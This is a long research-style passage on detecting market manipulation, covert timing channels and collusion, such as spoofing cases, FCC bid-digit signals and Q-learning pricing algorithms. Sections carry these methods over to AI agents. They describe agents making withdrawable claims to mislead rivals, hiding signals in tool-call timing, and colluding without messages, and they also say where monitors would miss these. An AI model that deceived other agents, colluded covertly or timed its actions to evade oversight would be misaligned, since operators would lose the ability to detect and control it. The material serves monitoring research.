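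The detector proposed by Tao and colleagues compares the order book just before and just after somebody buys or sells at the market price. If there are orders to buy 600 shares and to sell 600, half the volume is on the buy side. A spoofer who adds an order to sell 1,200 cuts the buy side's share to a quarter, and it returns to about half once the spoofer has bought and cancelled. For each trade, the detector tests whether the balance before it is closer to what normally precedes the balance seen afterwards, or to what the model predicts for a spoof. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the least shifting needed to turn one distribution into another. The method assumes a single spoofer in a single market that recovers at once, and without labelled cases nobody can measure how often its alarms would be right.

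### Orders that could have been spoofs

Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, studied cryptocurrency trading on the exchange Coinbase. They drew on Hawkes processes, which describe events that set off further events, as orders often do. The rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ),

where μ is a constant background rate and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of all earlier events. Each event raises the rate by an amount h that fades with time.

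Fabre and Challet measured recent trading activity with similar sums, in which an order waiting in the book counts for more if it is large and for less if it is old or far from the market price. A small neural network uses 30 of these sums and the gap between the best bid and ask to predict how the price will move over the next second.

One test for spoofing starts with a hypothetical trader who wants to trade $100 worth on the other side of the book from a large order. If this trader would have expected to do better by placing the large order too, allowing for the risk that it trades, the order could have been a spoof. Over four days in December, this was true of about 2.7 million (31%) of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500.

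The 31% measures how often spoofing would have been profitable. It is weak evidence of how often spoofing happened, and does not mean that traders placed 2.7 million spoofs. The trader with $100 is imaginary, and without identities Fabre and Challet could not check whether whoever placed the large order had a real one on the other side. Their rule also ignores whether the trader cancelled the order. An investor who really wants to buy $25,000 worth of bitcoin moves the price in the same way as a spoofer, because a spoof works only if it looks like an honest order.

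Fabre and Challet found that prices moved more after flagged large orders than after other large orders (0.0015% compared with 0.0005%). They took this as support for their method, but the method flags orders that are forecast to move the price, so the result mostly supports their price forecasts. Their examples are more suggestive, because some flagged orders came in bursts of the same round size, which probably means that one trader sent them. However, honest traders also place several orders at once.

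In *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lin and Yang (2025) tried to learn what spoofing looks like instead of specifying it in advance. They trained one neural network to compress the five best prices and volumes on each side of the order book into a short list of numbers from which it could reconstruct them. They trained a second to place manipulated stretches of trading close together and normal ones elsewhere. A standard anomaly detector then scored each stretch.

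The best version of the model reached an AUROC of 0.975 and found 95% of the manipulation. Without the two additions, the same underlying model reached 0.854 and found 73%. But only 40% of the best version's alarms were correct, and this share would be lower in a market where spoofing was rarer than in the test.

Real cases were too scarce, so Lin and Yang inserted the manipulation themselves into one day's data from 2015 for Cisco, Tesla and Intel shares. The high scores show that a detector can find the kind of spoofing its designers thought of. Real spoofers might behave differently, and the data treated as normal could contain unreported spoofing.

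### Honest traders who cancel

Market makers earn money by offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. When the market moves, they have to cancel and replace their offers quickly, or others will trade with them at outdated prices. Coscia's lawyers argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and that nothing tangible therefore distinguished him from the rest.

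Coscia's overall cancellation rate would have looked better than average. He placed 24,814 large orders and 6,782 small ones on the Intercontinental Exchange. From the two fill rates, we estimate that about 3,650 of them traded and about 88% did not, well below the 98% average. The difference in fill rates between his large and small orders gave him away. If size had made no difference, about 2,870 of the large orders would have traded, but only about 124 did. A compliance director at the exchange testified that traders normally use one order size with one cancellation rate, and that Coscia was the only person he had looked at in that period who used two.

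Repetition also helps distinguish spoofing from honest cancellation. If an honest trader has a 50% chance of cancelling a large order just after trading on the other side, twenty such cancellations in a row would happen by chance about once in a million series. However, an honest trader who follows a fixed rule will also repeat it, so investigators need to ask whether the rule makes sense. A market maker who has just sold will usually want to buy, so has little reason to cancel every large buy order at that moment.

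Profit can show who benefited from the cancelled orders. Sarao's real trades earned at least 1.7 times as much per contract while his first program was running as when he had no misleading orders in the market, and at least 3.2 times as much with his second program. When he briefly showed an order for 2,000 contracts, his trades on the other side were more than 16 times as profitable as his other trades. The 1.7 figure is weak evidence by itself, because Sarao may have switched the program on when he already expected the price to fall. That explanation fits the trades around the 2,000-contract order less well, since they took place while the order was showing or within a second of its cancellation.

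Regulators combine several such clues. The National Law Review lists the size of the suspicious orders, how they compare with the real ones, whether they are spread over several prices, how long they remain after the real order trades, and what share is cancelled. Honest market makers could easily show one or two of these signs in their orders.

### Claims that AI agents withdraw

AI agents can use a tactic similar to spoofing wherever they can make a claim and withdraw it. Suppose several agents share 100 processors. One agent reserves 80 of them, and a second agent sees that few are left and postpones its work. The first then cancels 75 of its reservations and runs its own small job without competition. Agents could do the same with bids in an auction or claims on tasks in a shared queue.

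A withdrawn reservation could also be a covert signal, for example if two agents have agreed that reserving exactly 83 processors means "leave the next contract to me". Investigators should compare how different agents react, because they would miss the signal if they looked only for large reservations and quick profits.

Besides who did what and when, the log would have to record the size of each claim and what other agents could see at the time. It should also show who controls each agent, for the same reason that Korea is moving from monitoring accounts to monitoring individuals.

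Several assumptions that work for markets would fail for AI agents. Coscia's programs followed rules that their designer could explain in court, but nobody can extract such rules from an AI model. The agent's instructions and written reasoning are the closest equivalent to Sarao's emails, but the reasoning may leave out the motive. An agent may also make too few claims during a task to establish a pattern. Investigators could pool many runs of the same model, but they might mistake a habit shared by all the copies for a strategy.

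Agents that are supposed to cooperate can have a good reason to withdraw a claim just after another agent reacts. If two agents claim the same task and one starts work, the other should withdraw. Because a well-designed agent would therefore show the same timing that looks suspicious in a market, a detector would have to check whether the agent still needed what it gave up and whether it gained anything by misleading the other.

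To test such a detector, researchers would need examples of both honest and deceptive withdrawals. For markets, these come from only a few court cases, and nobody appears to have published even that much for AI agents. Researchers could instruct some agents to bluff and compare them with uninstructed agents. But a detector trained on those examples would learn how agents bluff when told to, and an agent that learned to bluff without being told might do it differently.

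## Finding signals in the volume and timing of traffic

An investigator can look for signals by counting messages and measuring the gaps between them, without reading their content. Agents that flood a shared system slow it down for everyone else, and agents that communicate through timing have to change when they act. Most research on floods comes from stock exchanges, and most research on gaps comes from computer networks.

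### Floods of orders

An exchange's computers have to process every order and cancellation, then send the change to everyone who follows the order book. Quote stuffing adds to this work, and Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness (2016) explain in *Quote Stuffing* how that could be profitable. Other traders lose time processing the extra messages, while the trader who sent them knows to ignore them. The exchange that receives the extra messages may also fall behind other exchanges, so the same share briefly has two prices.

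In *Order Execution Quality in Equity Options Markets*, Griffith (2017) studied the effects of a fee at PHLX, an options exchange. PHLX proposed the fee in 2010, telling the SEC that professional traders were cancelling so many orders of one type that it affected the exchange's capacity to handle orders automatically. After the fee took effect, the cancellation rate fell by 26 percentage points more than on a comparison exchange, and the chance that an order traded rose by 16 points more.

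Egginton and colleagues searched US share trading in 2010 for short, intense spikes in quoting. They found some on every trading day, and over 74% of exchange-listed securities had at least one during the year. During these spikes, traders sent and cancelled far more orders than usual, and the orders were smaller and shorter-lived. Trading costs and short-term volatility also rose.

*Quote Stuffing and Market Quality* (Gao and Mizrach, 2017) gives an exact rule for finding such episodes in Nasdaq's records. A stock's high-frequency cancellations in a given minute must be at least 30 standard deviations above the average for the same minute of the day over the previous 22 trading days. If a stock usually has 200 such cancellations between 11:00 and 11:01, with a standard deviation of 50, the threshold is 1,700. For a stock that averages 10, with a standard deviation of 4, the threshold would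 be only 130, so Gao and Mizrach also require at least 500 cancellations. Finally, they exclude a burst if the stock was in a Reuters story that day, the day before or the day after. Apple had more than 100 bursts between 2008 and 2012, and this step removed all of them.

Even with such a strict rule, an average of 917 episodes a day qualified in 2011, the peak year. From 2008 to 2016, the median gap between the best bid and ask on Nasdaq was 0.234% in the minute after an episode began, compared with 0.200% in the same minute a day earlier. At the 90th percentile, the range of prices within a minute rose from 0.43% to 1.11%. It is hard to say how much of this the cancellations caused, because whatever sets off a burst can also move the price, and Reuters doesn't report everything that traders react to.

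Trading rose during the episodes, even in 98 extreme ones with more than 100,000 cancellations in a minute. It should have fallen if floods of orders were blocking other traders. Gao and Mizrach did find some evidence of delay in the feed that combines prices from all US exchanges. In 2015 and 2016, it took about 80,000 extra messages across Nasdaq to slow this feed by a millisecond, but during an episode only 268 extra messages in the affected stock had the same effect. The additional effect was statistically significant in only about 11 to 15% of episodes. Gao and Mizrach weren't looking for covert signals, but a confederate who timed the feed could in principle read such a delay as a bit, as with the busy disk in Lampson's example.

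Enforcement cases provide little evidence that anyone slows exchanges on purpose. Egginton and colleagues mention that FINRA, which regulates US brokers, fined Trillium Brokerage Services and nine of its traders $2.26 million in 2010. But FINRA accused them of layering, a kind of spoofing that uses several fake orders, not of causing congestion.

### Bursts that nobody planned

Two trading algorithms can produce a burst of quotes by reacting to each other. One changes its quote, the other responds, and the first responds to that. Egginton and colleagues point out that if the two never settle, they will generate many quotes without any plan to manipulate the market.

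In an Edgeworth cycle, sellers undercut one another in small steps until almost no profit is left, then one raises its price and the cycle restarts. Hasbrouck, in *Short-Term Volatility in Bids and Offers*, studied price changes over periods as short as 50 milliseconds and concluded that this kind of competition was a more likely source of them than quote stuffing or spoofing.

Market makers also have an ordinary reason to send many quotes for each trade. In a model by Rosu, Sojli and Tham (2020), market makers monitor neglected, hard-to-understand stocks more closely and so update their quotes more often. A screen based on the ratio of quotes to trades would therefore tend to flag these stocks.

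Bugs cause some bursts of traffic. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* describes one minute in June 2013 when a faulty server at the trading firm Citadel kept sending orders that had already traded. The orders moved the price of S&P 500 futures, and Citadel paid a $70,000 fine although it had not intended to send the orders.

### Six channels in alphabetical order

*The Externalities of High Frequency Trading*, a working paper by Gai, Yao and Ye, uses the design of Nasdaq's data feed to distinguish congestion from the effects of news. Nasdaq sent messages through six channels and assigned stocks to them by the first letter of their ticker: A to B, C to D, E to I, J to N, O to R, and S to Z. A trader who floods one channel slows down everybody who relies on it, and may then be able to use another channel to trade faster than they can. But news about oil or banking affects stocks in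 every channel. If message traffic for stocks in the same channel moves together more than market-wide traffic explains, the shared channel is a likely reason.

They counted the messages for each of 2,377 stocks in every minute of 55 trading days, from 19 March to 7 June 2010. David, in *Know Thy Model*, a critical blog post, sets out their calculation, which has two steps. The first estimates how busy a channel should be, given how busy the market is:

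channel messages = a + b × market messages + e

The remainder e is the channel's excess traffic in that minute. If channel 1 normally carries 10,000 messages when the market has 60,000, and it carries 13,000, then e is 3,000. The second step asks whether the excess helps to predict the traffic of a single stock:

stock's messages = c + d × market messages + γ × e + error

If γ is 0.001, a stock tends to have three extra messages in that minute. Before running the regression on a stock's own channel, Gai, Yao and Ye subtract the stock's messages from the channel's total, because otherwise those messages would be on both sides of the regression. They also run it on the five other channels as a check, for 14,262 regressions in all. They average the results into a six-by-six table, which shows that stocks have a positive γ for their own channel, as the congestion theory predicts.

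David objects that the counts include orders that led to trades, whereas quote stuffing consists of orders that don't. He also doubts the strategy, because a trader who wants an advantage in one stock should flood every channel except the one that carries it. Searching for floods in one channel at a time may therefore target the wrong pattern.

David's main objection rests on a simulation with random numbers. He gave most of the stocks about 5,000 messages a minute and made a few in each channel ten times as busy. Each day he also made between 1 and 30 additional stocks busy, chosen from a group of 200. The regressions gave positive results about as large as the real ones, although the simulation included no quote stuffing.

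But the simulated stocks are not independent. David appears to have drawn the number of busy stocks separately for each channel. When a channel has 30 busy stocks, each of the 200 has a 15% chance of being one of them, compared with 0.5% when there is only one. The stocks in a channel therefore do get busy together, and the regressions correctly detect this. The simulation shows that a channel with busy days would look the same as a channel with congestion.

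Real channels might well have busy days. Companies with similar names often have similar tickers, and some of them are in the same business. Subtracting each stock's daily average before running the regressions would be a simple check, because it would remove differences between days and leave only the bursts within them. Busy days also reduce the effective sample size. If activity varies mostly from day to day, the sample's 21,450 minutes amount to little more than 55 observations per channel.

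Even if congestion does cause the co-movement, this does not show whether the congestion was deliberate. Two algorithms reacting to each other would clog a channel just as effectively as a trader who intended to.

### The regularity test

A timing channel needs far fewer messages than a flood. Cabuk, Brodley and Shields (2004), in *IP Covert Timing Channels*, built one between Purdue and Georgetown universities. The sender and receiver agreed on an interval length, and in each interval the sender transmitted one packet for a 1 and nothing for a 0. With intervals of 0.06 seconds, the channel carried 16.7 bits per second, and about 98% of the characters arrived correctly.

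The gaps between these packets are close to whole multiples of the interval, and the mixture of gaps stays much the same throughout the message. Ordinary traffic varies more, since a person who loads a web page may then spend a minute reading it. The regularity test uses this difference. It divides the traffic into windows of, say, 100 packets and calculates the standard deviation σ of the gaps in each window. Then it compares every pair of windows:

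regularity = standard deviation of |σᵢ − σⱼ| / σᵢ over all pairs i < j

A low score is suspicious. Suppose three windows have standard deviations of 10, 10 and 11 milliseconds. The relative differences are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is about 0.06. With standard deviations of 5, 20 and 60 milliseconds, the relative differences are 3, 11 and 2, and the score is about 4.9.

In samples of 2,000 packets, the covert channel scored 4.6 on average, while real traffic averaged from 16.5 for file transfers to 34.3 for web browsing. The test detected every simple channel with no false alarms. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because Cabuk and colleagues tested only ten flows of each kind of ordinary traffic, and a test with a 10% false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms on ten flows about one time in three. They also found a file transfer and a stream of UDP traffic (a protocol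 that sends packets without waiting for replies) that looked about as regular as the covert channel. A program that sends data as fast as it can naturally produces even gaps between packets.

The test failed when the sender switched between intervals of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 seconds, or mixed in stretches of ordinary traffic. A second test by Cabuk and colleagues sorts the gaps between packets by length and counts how many are nearly equal to the next one in the list. About 40% of the covert channel's gaps were within 0.5% of the next gap, compared with 11% for web traffic. Switching between the three intervals made little difference, because it still produces only a few distinct gaps. However, the test missed at least 87% of the channels when ordinary traffic replaced half of the packets, which also halves how much the sender can transmit.

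### What entropy adds

The regularity test looks only at how much the gaps vary. It ignores their order, which can be more revealing. Suppose gaps alternate strictly between short and long. Half are short, so a gap taken singly has an entropy of 1 bit, as unpredictable as a coin flip. To see what the previous gap adds, take the entropy of pairs and subtract the entropy of single gaps:

H(second | first) = H(first, second) − H(first)

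If the gaps between messages alternate between short and long, single gaps have 1 bit of entropy. The only pairs are short-long and long-short, each half the time, so pairs also have 1 bit. The difference is 0, which means that anyone who knows the last gap can predict the next one exactly. In ordinary traffic, the next gap is always somewhat uncertain.

Strict alternation between short and long gaps is easy to detect, but it can't carry a message after the first gap because the receiver learns nothing new. The same is true of a heartbeat signal, which a program sends to show that it is still running. A sender can communicate efficiently by encrypting the message and using a short gap for 0 and a long one for 1. The gaps are then like independent coin flips, and each has 1 bit of entropy even when the previous gap is known. Ordinary traffic lies in between. For example, if short and long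 gaps are each followed by a gap of the same kind 90% of the time, the entropy given the previous gap is 0.47 bits. A detector should therefore look for traffic that is either too regular or too disorderly.

*Detecting Covert Timing Channels* (Gianvecchio and Wang, 2007) tests both individual gaps between packets and sequences of gaps. Its entropy test divides gaps into 65,536 bins, chosen so that ordinary traffic fills them evenly, and gives a low score if a sample fills them unevenly. Its conditional entropy test uses only five bins and measures how well the preceding gaps predict the next one.

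The test needs a correction for long sequences. Suppose it uses six gaps to predict the seventh. If the gaps are sorted into five bins, six gaps can form 15,625 patterns. With random gaps, most of the patterns that occur in a sample of 2,000 packets will therefore occur only once. Only one gap follows each of these patterns in the sample, so the seventh gap seems perfectly predictable although it is random. To correct for this, Gianvecchio and Wang add a penalty to the score equal to the share of patterns that occur only once, multiplied by the entropy of a single gap. They calculate the corrected score for several pattern lengths and use the lowest.

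They tried these tests on three channels, along with the regularity test and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two distributions. One was the simple channel of Cabuk and colleagues with changing intervals. Another, the replay channel, takes real gaps from recorded traffic, sending one of the shorter ones for a 0 and one of the longer ones for a 1. JitterBug is a device in a keyboard that delays keystrokes by up to 20 milliseconds to leak what somebody types. With thresholds that flag 1% of ordinary samples, the tests caught these shares:

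| Test | Simple channel | Replay channel | JitterBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Entropy of single gaps | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The regularity test did badly because ordinary traffic sometimes contains a window of nearly equal gaps. The σ of that window is close to zero, so dividing by it gives a huge number. One such window can make a whole covert sample look legitimate.

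The replay channel uses real gaps between packets, so single gaps look normal, but it plays them in an order that depends on the message. This destroys the links between neighbouring gaps and makes the sequence less predictable than ordinary web traffic. The channel's conditional entropy averaged 2.22 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five bins, while web traffic averaged 1.96.

JitterBug has the opposite weakness. It keeps the typist's gaps in order and lengthens them by only 10 milliseconds on average, from 1.264 to 1.274 seconds, so the conditional entropy hardly changes. But the delays move gaps between the entropy test's 65,536 fine bins, and that test adds up many small differences that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test misses. The cutoff that Gianvecchio and Wang print for the entropy test must be a misprint, because it would flag most ordinary traffic. The average scores are far apart,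 at 9.4 for JitterBug and 19.4 for ordinary traffic.

Running both entropy tests would have caught all three channels, with a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. But Gianvecchio and Wang had ten million packets of each type of ordinary traffic to set the bins, and the test samples came from similar traffic. A sender with access to the same traffic could try to copy its sequences of gaps between packets as well as the individual gaps.

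Later work has mostly extended these tests. *Real-Time GPU-based Timing Channel Detection using Entropy*, from the University of California, Davis, runs the corrected conditional entropy test on graphics processors to keep up with fast networks. It targets channels that imitate a statistical model of ordinary traffic. It should be much faster than the original, but it uses the same statistic, so it would probably still have trouble detecting JitterBug. *The role of hierarchical entropy analysis in the detection and time-scale determination* addresses the choice of window by repeatedly dividing the gaps to find the time scale at which a channel is most visible. This could help detect a sender who signals only occasionally. Its test used simulated channels, which are usually tidier than real ones.

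### Tool calls, shared servers and queues

An AI agent usually calls tools one after another, so the intervals between its calls could carry a message, as gaps between packets can. The agent could wait two seconds to send a 0 and four to send a 1, and another agent that can see the requests arrive could read the message.

Each interval also includes the time the model spends writing its next step, any wait for a free processor, the time the tool takes to run, and the delay on the network. Scheduling can make intervals that carry no message look like a code. If a scheduler releases requests once a second, every gap becomes a whole number of seconds, like the gaps in Cabuk and colleagues' channel. A program that retries a failed request after one second, then two, then four will also produce suspiciously regular gaps.

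Network delay distorts covert signals as well as innocent patterns. When the average round trip between Purdue and Georgetown rose from 31.5 to 42 milliseconds and became more variable, the accuracy of the covert channel fell from 100% to 82%, even with intervals of 0.08 seconds. Delay offers limited protection, however, because a sender can use longer intervals, and an agent that waits 20 or 60 seconds will get its message through almost any network.

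The log should record when the agent requested each tool call, when the scheduler released it, when the server received it and when the server replied. An investigator can then test the part of the delay that the agent controls separately from the timing that a receiver could have seen. An agent can also delay a request by writing a longer chain of reasoning, and timestamps alone can't distinguish this from work on a harder problem.

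The entropy tests may also need more data than a single agent produces. At one tool call every ten seconds, collecting 2,000 gaps between calls takes more than five and a half hours. An agent that encodes one bit in each gap could have sent 2,000 bits by then, far more than suppliers need to agree on who wins a contract. Pooling many agents gives a larger sample sooner, but hides a signal that only one pair is using. The ordinary pattern also changes whenever the developer changes the model, the tools or the tasks, so a baseline from last month may no longer apply.

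Bursts on a shared server are easier to find. Gao and Mizrach's rule needs only the number of requests per minute and a few weeks of history, and it would probably have flagged the traffic that brought down OpenAI's package server in July. But the rule compares each minute with the same minute on earlier days, which suits an exchange that opens at the same time every morning. AI agents start whenever somebody launches a job, and if a scheduler starts a thousand at once, they will all install the same software in the same minute. To exclude bursts like these, the investigator needs a record of launches, updates and outages in place of the Reuters filter.

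Network delay can create bursts too. Requests that agents sent evenly over ten seconds may arrive together after a short interruption, and there will be more of them than usual if the interruption was long enough for the agents to give up and retry. A burst can itself cause delay, but comparing when requests left the agents with when they arrived would show which came first.

The alphabetical design also works well for agents that wait in separate queues. Suppose 40 agents are divided among four queues of ten, so that 180 pairs share a queue and 600 don't. If request rates rise and fall together much more closely in pairs that share a queue than in other pairs, something about the queue is probably responsible. An operator can improve on Nasdaq by assigning agents at random, so that agents with related tasks aren't systematically grouped together, as they might be by a scheduler seeking efficiency.

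Scheduling is the main confounder in this comparison, because agents in one queue wait for one another. If a long job holds up the queue, all ten agents pause and then resume together. Network delay has the same effect if each queue has its own connection. Such delays affect all 45 pairs in a queue, though, while a covert signal should affect mainly the sender and its partner. The investigator should therefore compare each pair with the other pairs in its own queue, using both the times when agents requested tool calls and the times when the queue released them. A pair that still stands out may be signalling, or may just have been working on similar tasks. If similar tasks are the cause, the link should weaken when the operator gives the two agents different ones.

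## Coordination through bids and prices, with and without signals

Prices have to be visible for a market to work, which also makes them convenient for sending messages. Competitors have put messages in the last digits of bids and the small print of fares. But tacit collusion needs no message, so an investigator who looks only for signals will miss it.

### Market numbers in the last three digits

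The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions the right to use radio frequencies. Between August 1996 and January 1997 it offered 1,479 licences in 493 numbered local markets. Companies could bid on any licence until a round passed with no new bids, and after each round the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran into the millions, so a bidder could use the last three digits of a bid to identify a market at almost no cost.

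*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how USWest and McLeod competed for market 378, Rochester, Minnesota. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378, ending in Rochester's market number, for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder since round 24. McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than before to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, where McLeod was also leading. McLeod then stopped bidding on Rochester.

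If the last three digits of bids were random, about half of all bids would end in some market's number, so a match alone means little. But only one in a thousand would match the particular market that two companies were fighting over. Cramton and Schwartz also looked for a motive. Their program searched all 23,157 bids for cases where a company had just been outbid for a licence it was still trying to win, and then outbid the same rival in a market where it had shown no interest for ten rounds. The program found 559 candidates from round 40 onwards. After checking by hand, Cramton and Schwartz confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 of which included bids containing market numbers.

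In the other 14 bouts, the bidders used no code. A company that loses a licence and immediately outbids the winner somewhere else conveys a threat without one. Where bidders did use coded digits, the threat was clearer and much easier for an investigator to find.

Some unusual bid endings were innocent. One company, NorthCoast, ended many of its bids in 011 as a kind of signature, and 1,551 bids ended in 1, probably because bidders wanted to beat a round number by a dollar. Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Justice Department on these auctions, warn that the apparent signals may be coincidental and make no claim about anyone's intent. Still, it is hard to believe that two bids ended in 378 by coincidence while bidders were competing for market 378.

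The signals' cost to the government is less clear. Six companies that signalled regularly won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. In two of the auction's three frequency blocks, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. Yet the licences that companies won directly through signalling were not noticeably cheaper. This may be because companies signalled about the licences they fought over hardest, or because the threat of retaliation kept prices down everywhere.

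Mercury had started seven of the 23 coded bouts, and the FCC fined it $650,000 in 1997. The FCC later made bidders choose from nine fixed increments, which reduced the information a bid could carry from about 10 bits, using three free digits, to about 3.2 bits. Three such bids can still identify any of 493 markets, and the rule does not prevent retaliation without a code.

### Fares that nobody could buy

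In 1992 the US government accused eight airlines of fixing prices through the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they owned jointly. The company collected fares and sent changes every weekday to the airlines and to travel agents' booking systems. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) describes how the airlines allegedly used the company to negotiate.

An airline could file a fare with a first ticket date, before which nobody could buy it. It might file an increase with a date two weeks away and wait for other airlines to respond. They could file the same increase, suggest a different one, or add more routes. The airlines could keep postponing the date until all had filed the same fares for the same day. No airline lost customers in the meantime, because the old fares were still on sale.

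Airlines could also trade one discount for another. Suppose airline A offers a cheap fare on a route that matters to airline B. B files a cheap fare on one of A's most profitable routes, with a last ticket date a few days away and a footnote code that it uses for no other fare with that date. B may give the new fare a name and price similar to those of A's discount, so that A sees the connection. A can accept by putting the same last ticket date on its own discount, and both then expire together.

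The fare codes and footnotes revealed signalling because they were of little use to customers. Travel agents could look up only one route at a time and could not see the footnote codes, while the airlines had programs that sorted the fare changes and showed the links between them. Some footnotes had different codes but identical contents. The settlement also banned an airline from putting letters that identified a competitor into its fare codes.

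Airlines could have published the dates innocently, to tell customers when fares would change. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that airlines changed or withdrew the dates so often that nobody could rely on them, though it let airlines go on advertising the end of a genuine promotion. It also conceded that some coordination was likely even without the system, because competitors could see each other's current fares and many routes had few airlines. United and USAir settled in 1992 without admitting anything. The Federal Register (1994) contains a similar proposed judgment for the remaining airlines, so the case ended in settlements, without a finding that the fares were messages.

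### The missing odd eighths

Dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange once quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found almost no quotes at odd eighths (such as 1/8 or 3/8) for 70 of 100 actively traded securities, including Apple. If every bid and ask is an even number of eighths, the gap between the best bid and the best ask is at least $0.25, and dealers earn that gap. Christie and Schultz tested several ordinary explanations, such as trading activity, but none explained the missing quotes. They suspected that the dealers had an implicit agreement.

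Unlike the 378 bids, the avoidance of odd eighths has zero entropy while every dealer does it, so it gives the other dealers no new information. A quote at an odd eighth would be informative, because it would show that a dealer had stopped following the pattern.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. According to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994), dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and the average gap fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. In the two stocks with data on individual dealers' quotes, the paper found that virtually all dealers had switched together. It is hard to see how the dealers' costs could have halved overnight, so the change suggested that they had been coordinating their quotes.

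The innocent explanations mostly concern dealers' costs. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, notes that dealers had to honour their quotes for at least 1,000 shares and could lose money to better-informed traders. They would therefore keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices in risky stocks, and dealers who quote wide gaps tend to use round numbers. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer whatever the others quote. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, present a model in which competition does not necessarily reduce the gap to cost when prices move in fixed steps.

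Benston also notes that other researchers did not find the sudden drop in most of the 70 stocks. But *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) found 67 stocks whose dealers started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. Dealers often switched within a day, and the gap changed dramatically when they did.

Another way to test the costs explanation is to watch stocks that leave Nasdaq. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, found that the gap between bid and ask prices shrank most for stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, which suggests that costs did not explain the wide gaps. Benston repeated the analysis without the stocks that had the narrowest and widest gaps, and the result reversed. Neither researcher was neutral, since Barclay was a consultant to investors who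 were suing the dealers, and the dealers' association had once hired Benston to review the original research.

Telephone recordings provided better evidence than either analysis because they showed that at least some dealers had talked to each other. Government investigators, who knew where to look because of the missing quotes, found traders asking other firms to change their quotes or berating them for "breaking the spread". Benston accepts that some dealers tried to fix prices, but doubts that many did or that it worked. The dealers settled the investors' lawsuit for $925 million.

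Showing dealers' names with their quotes may have helped deter them from using odd prices. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) predicted that dealers would use odd prices more often when they could quote anonymously and nobody could retaliate, and their results fit the prediction. The operator of a market for AI agents could run the same comparison by hiding the agents' names some of the time.

### Two algorithms in a price game

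Pricing algorithms can keep prices high without exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

They learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each algorithm keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it can charge. The situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last time. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, so the table has 3,375 cells. Each cell contains a number Q, which estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every period the algorithm updates the cell it has just used:

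new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation).

Here α determines how fast new experience replaces old, and δ how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. If the seller earns 0.3 and the best cell in the new situation contains 5.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04.

An algorithm that always chose the highest Q would never find out about the alternatives, so the algorithms start by choosing at random and do so less and less often. In the main experiment they still chose 67% of prices at random after 100,000 periods, but only about 2% after a million.

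The two products are similar but not identical. Seller 1's sales are

q₁ = A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1), where A = exp((2 − price) / 0.25),

and each unit costs 1 to make. If both sellers charge 1.47, neither can do better by changing its price alone. This is the competitive outcome, and each earns 0.22 per period. Somebody who owned both firms would charge 1.92 for each product and earn 0.34 on each. But if one of two separate sellers charges 1.92, the other can earn 0.41 by charging 1.66. High prices will last only if something stops the sellers from taking this extra 0.07.

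Calvano and colleagues measured success by the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers captured:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

On a scale where the competitive profit is 0% and the profit of a perfect cartel is 100%, sellers averaged 85% over 1,000 repetitions of the main experiment, or a profit of about 0.32 each. The average fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

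### The forced price cut

A high Δ does not explain why neither seller undercuts the other. To find out, Calvano and colleagues let the algorithms finish learning, then forced one to cut its price for one period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other algorithm kept following its learned strategy, and the first returned to its own in the next period.

When one algorithm was forced to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases they returned to their original prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut made the first algorithm worse off in more than 95% of cases and reduced its discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average.

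A seller that responds to a competitor's price cut with its own is not necessarily punishing the competitor. If both sellers charged 1.78 and the experimenters forced one down to 1.62, the other would respond with about 1.54 on average. According to the demand formula, that price is also the best response for a short-sighted seller, which considers only the next period and expects its competitor to stay at 1.62.

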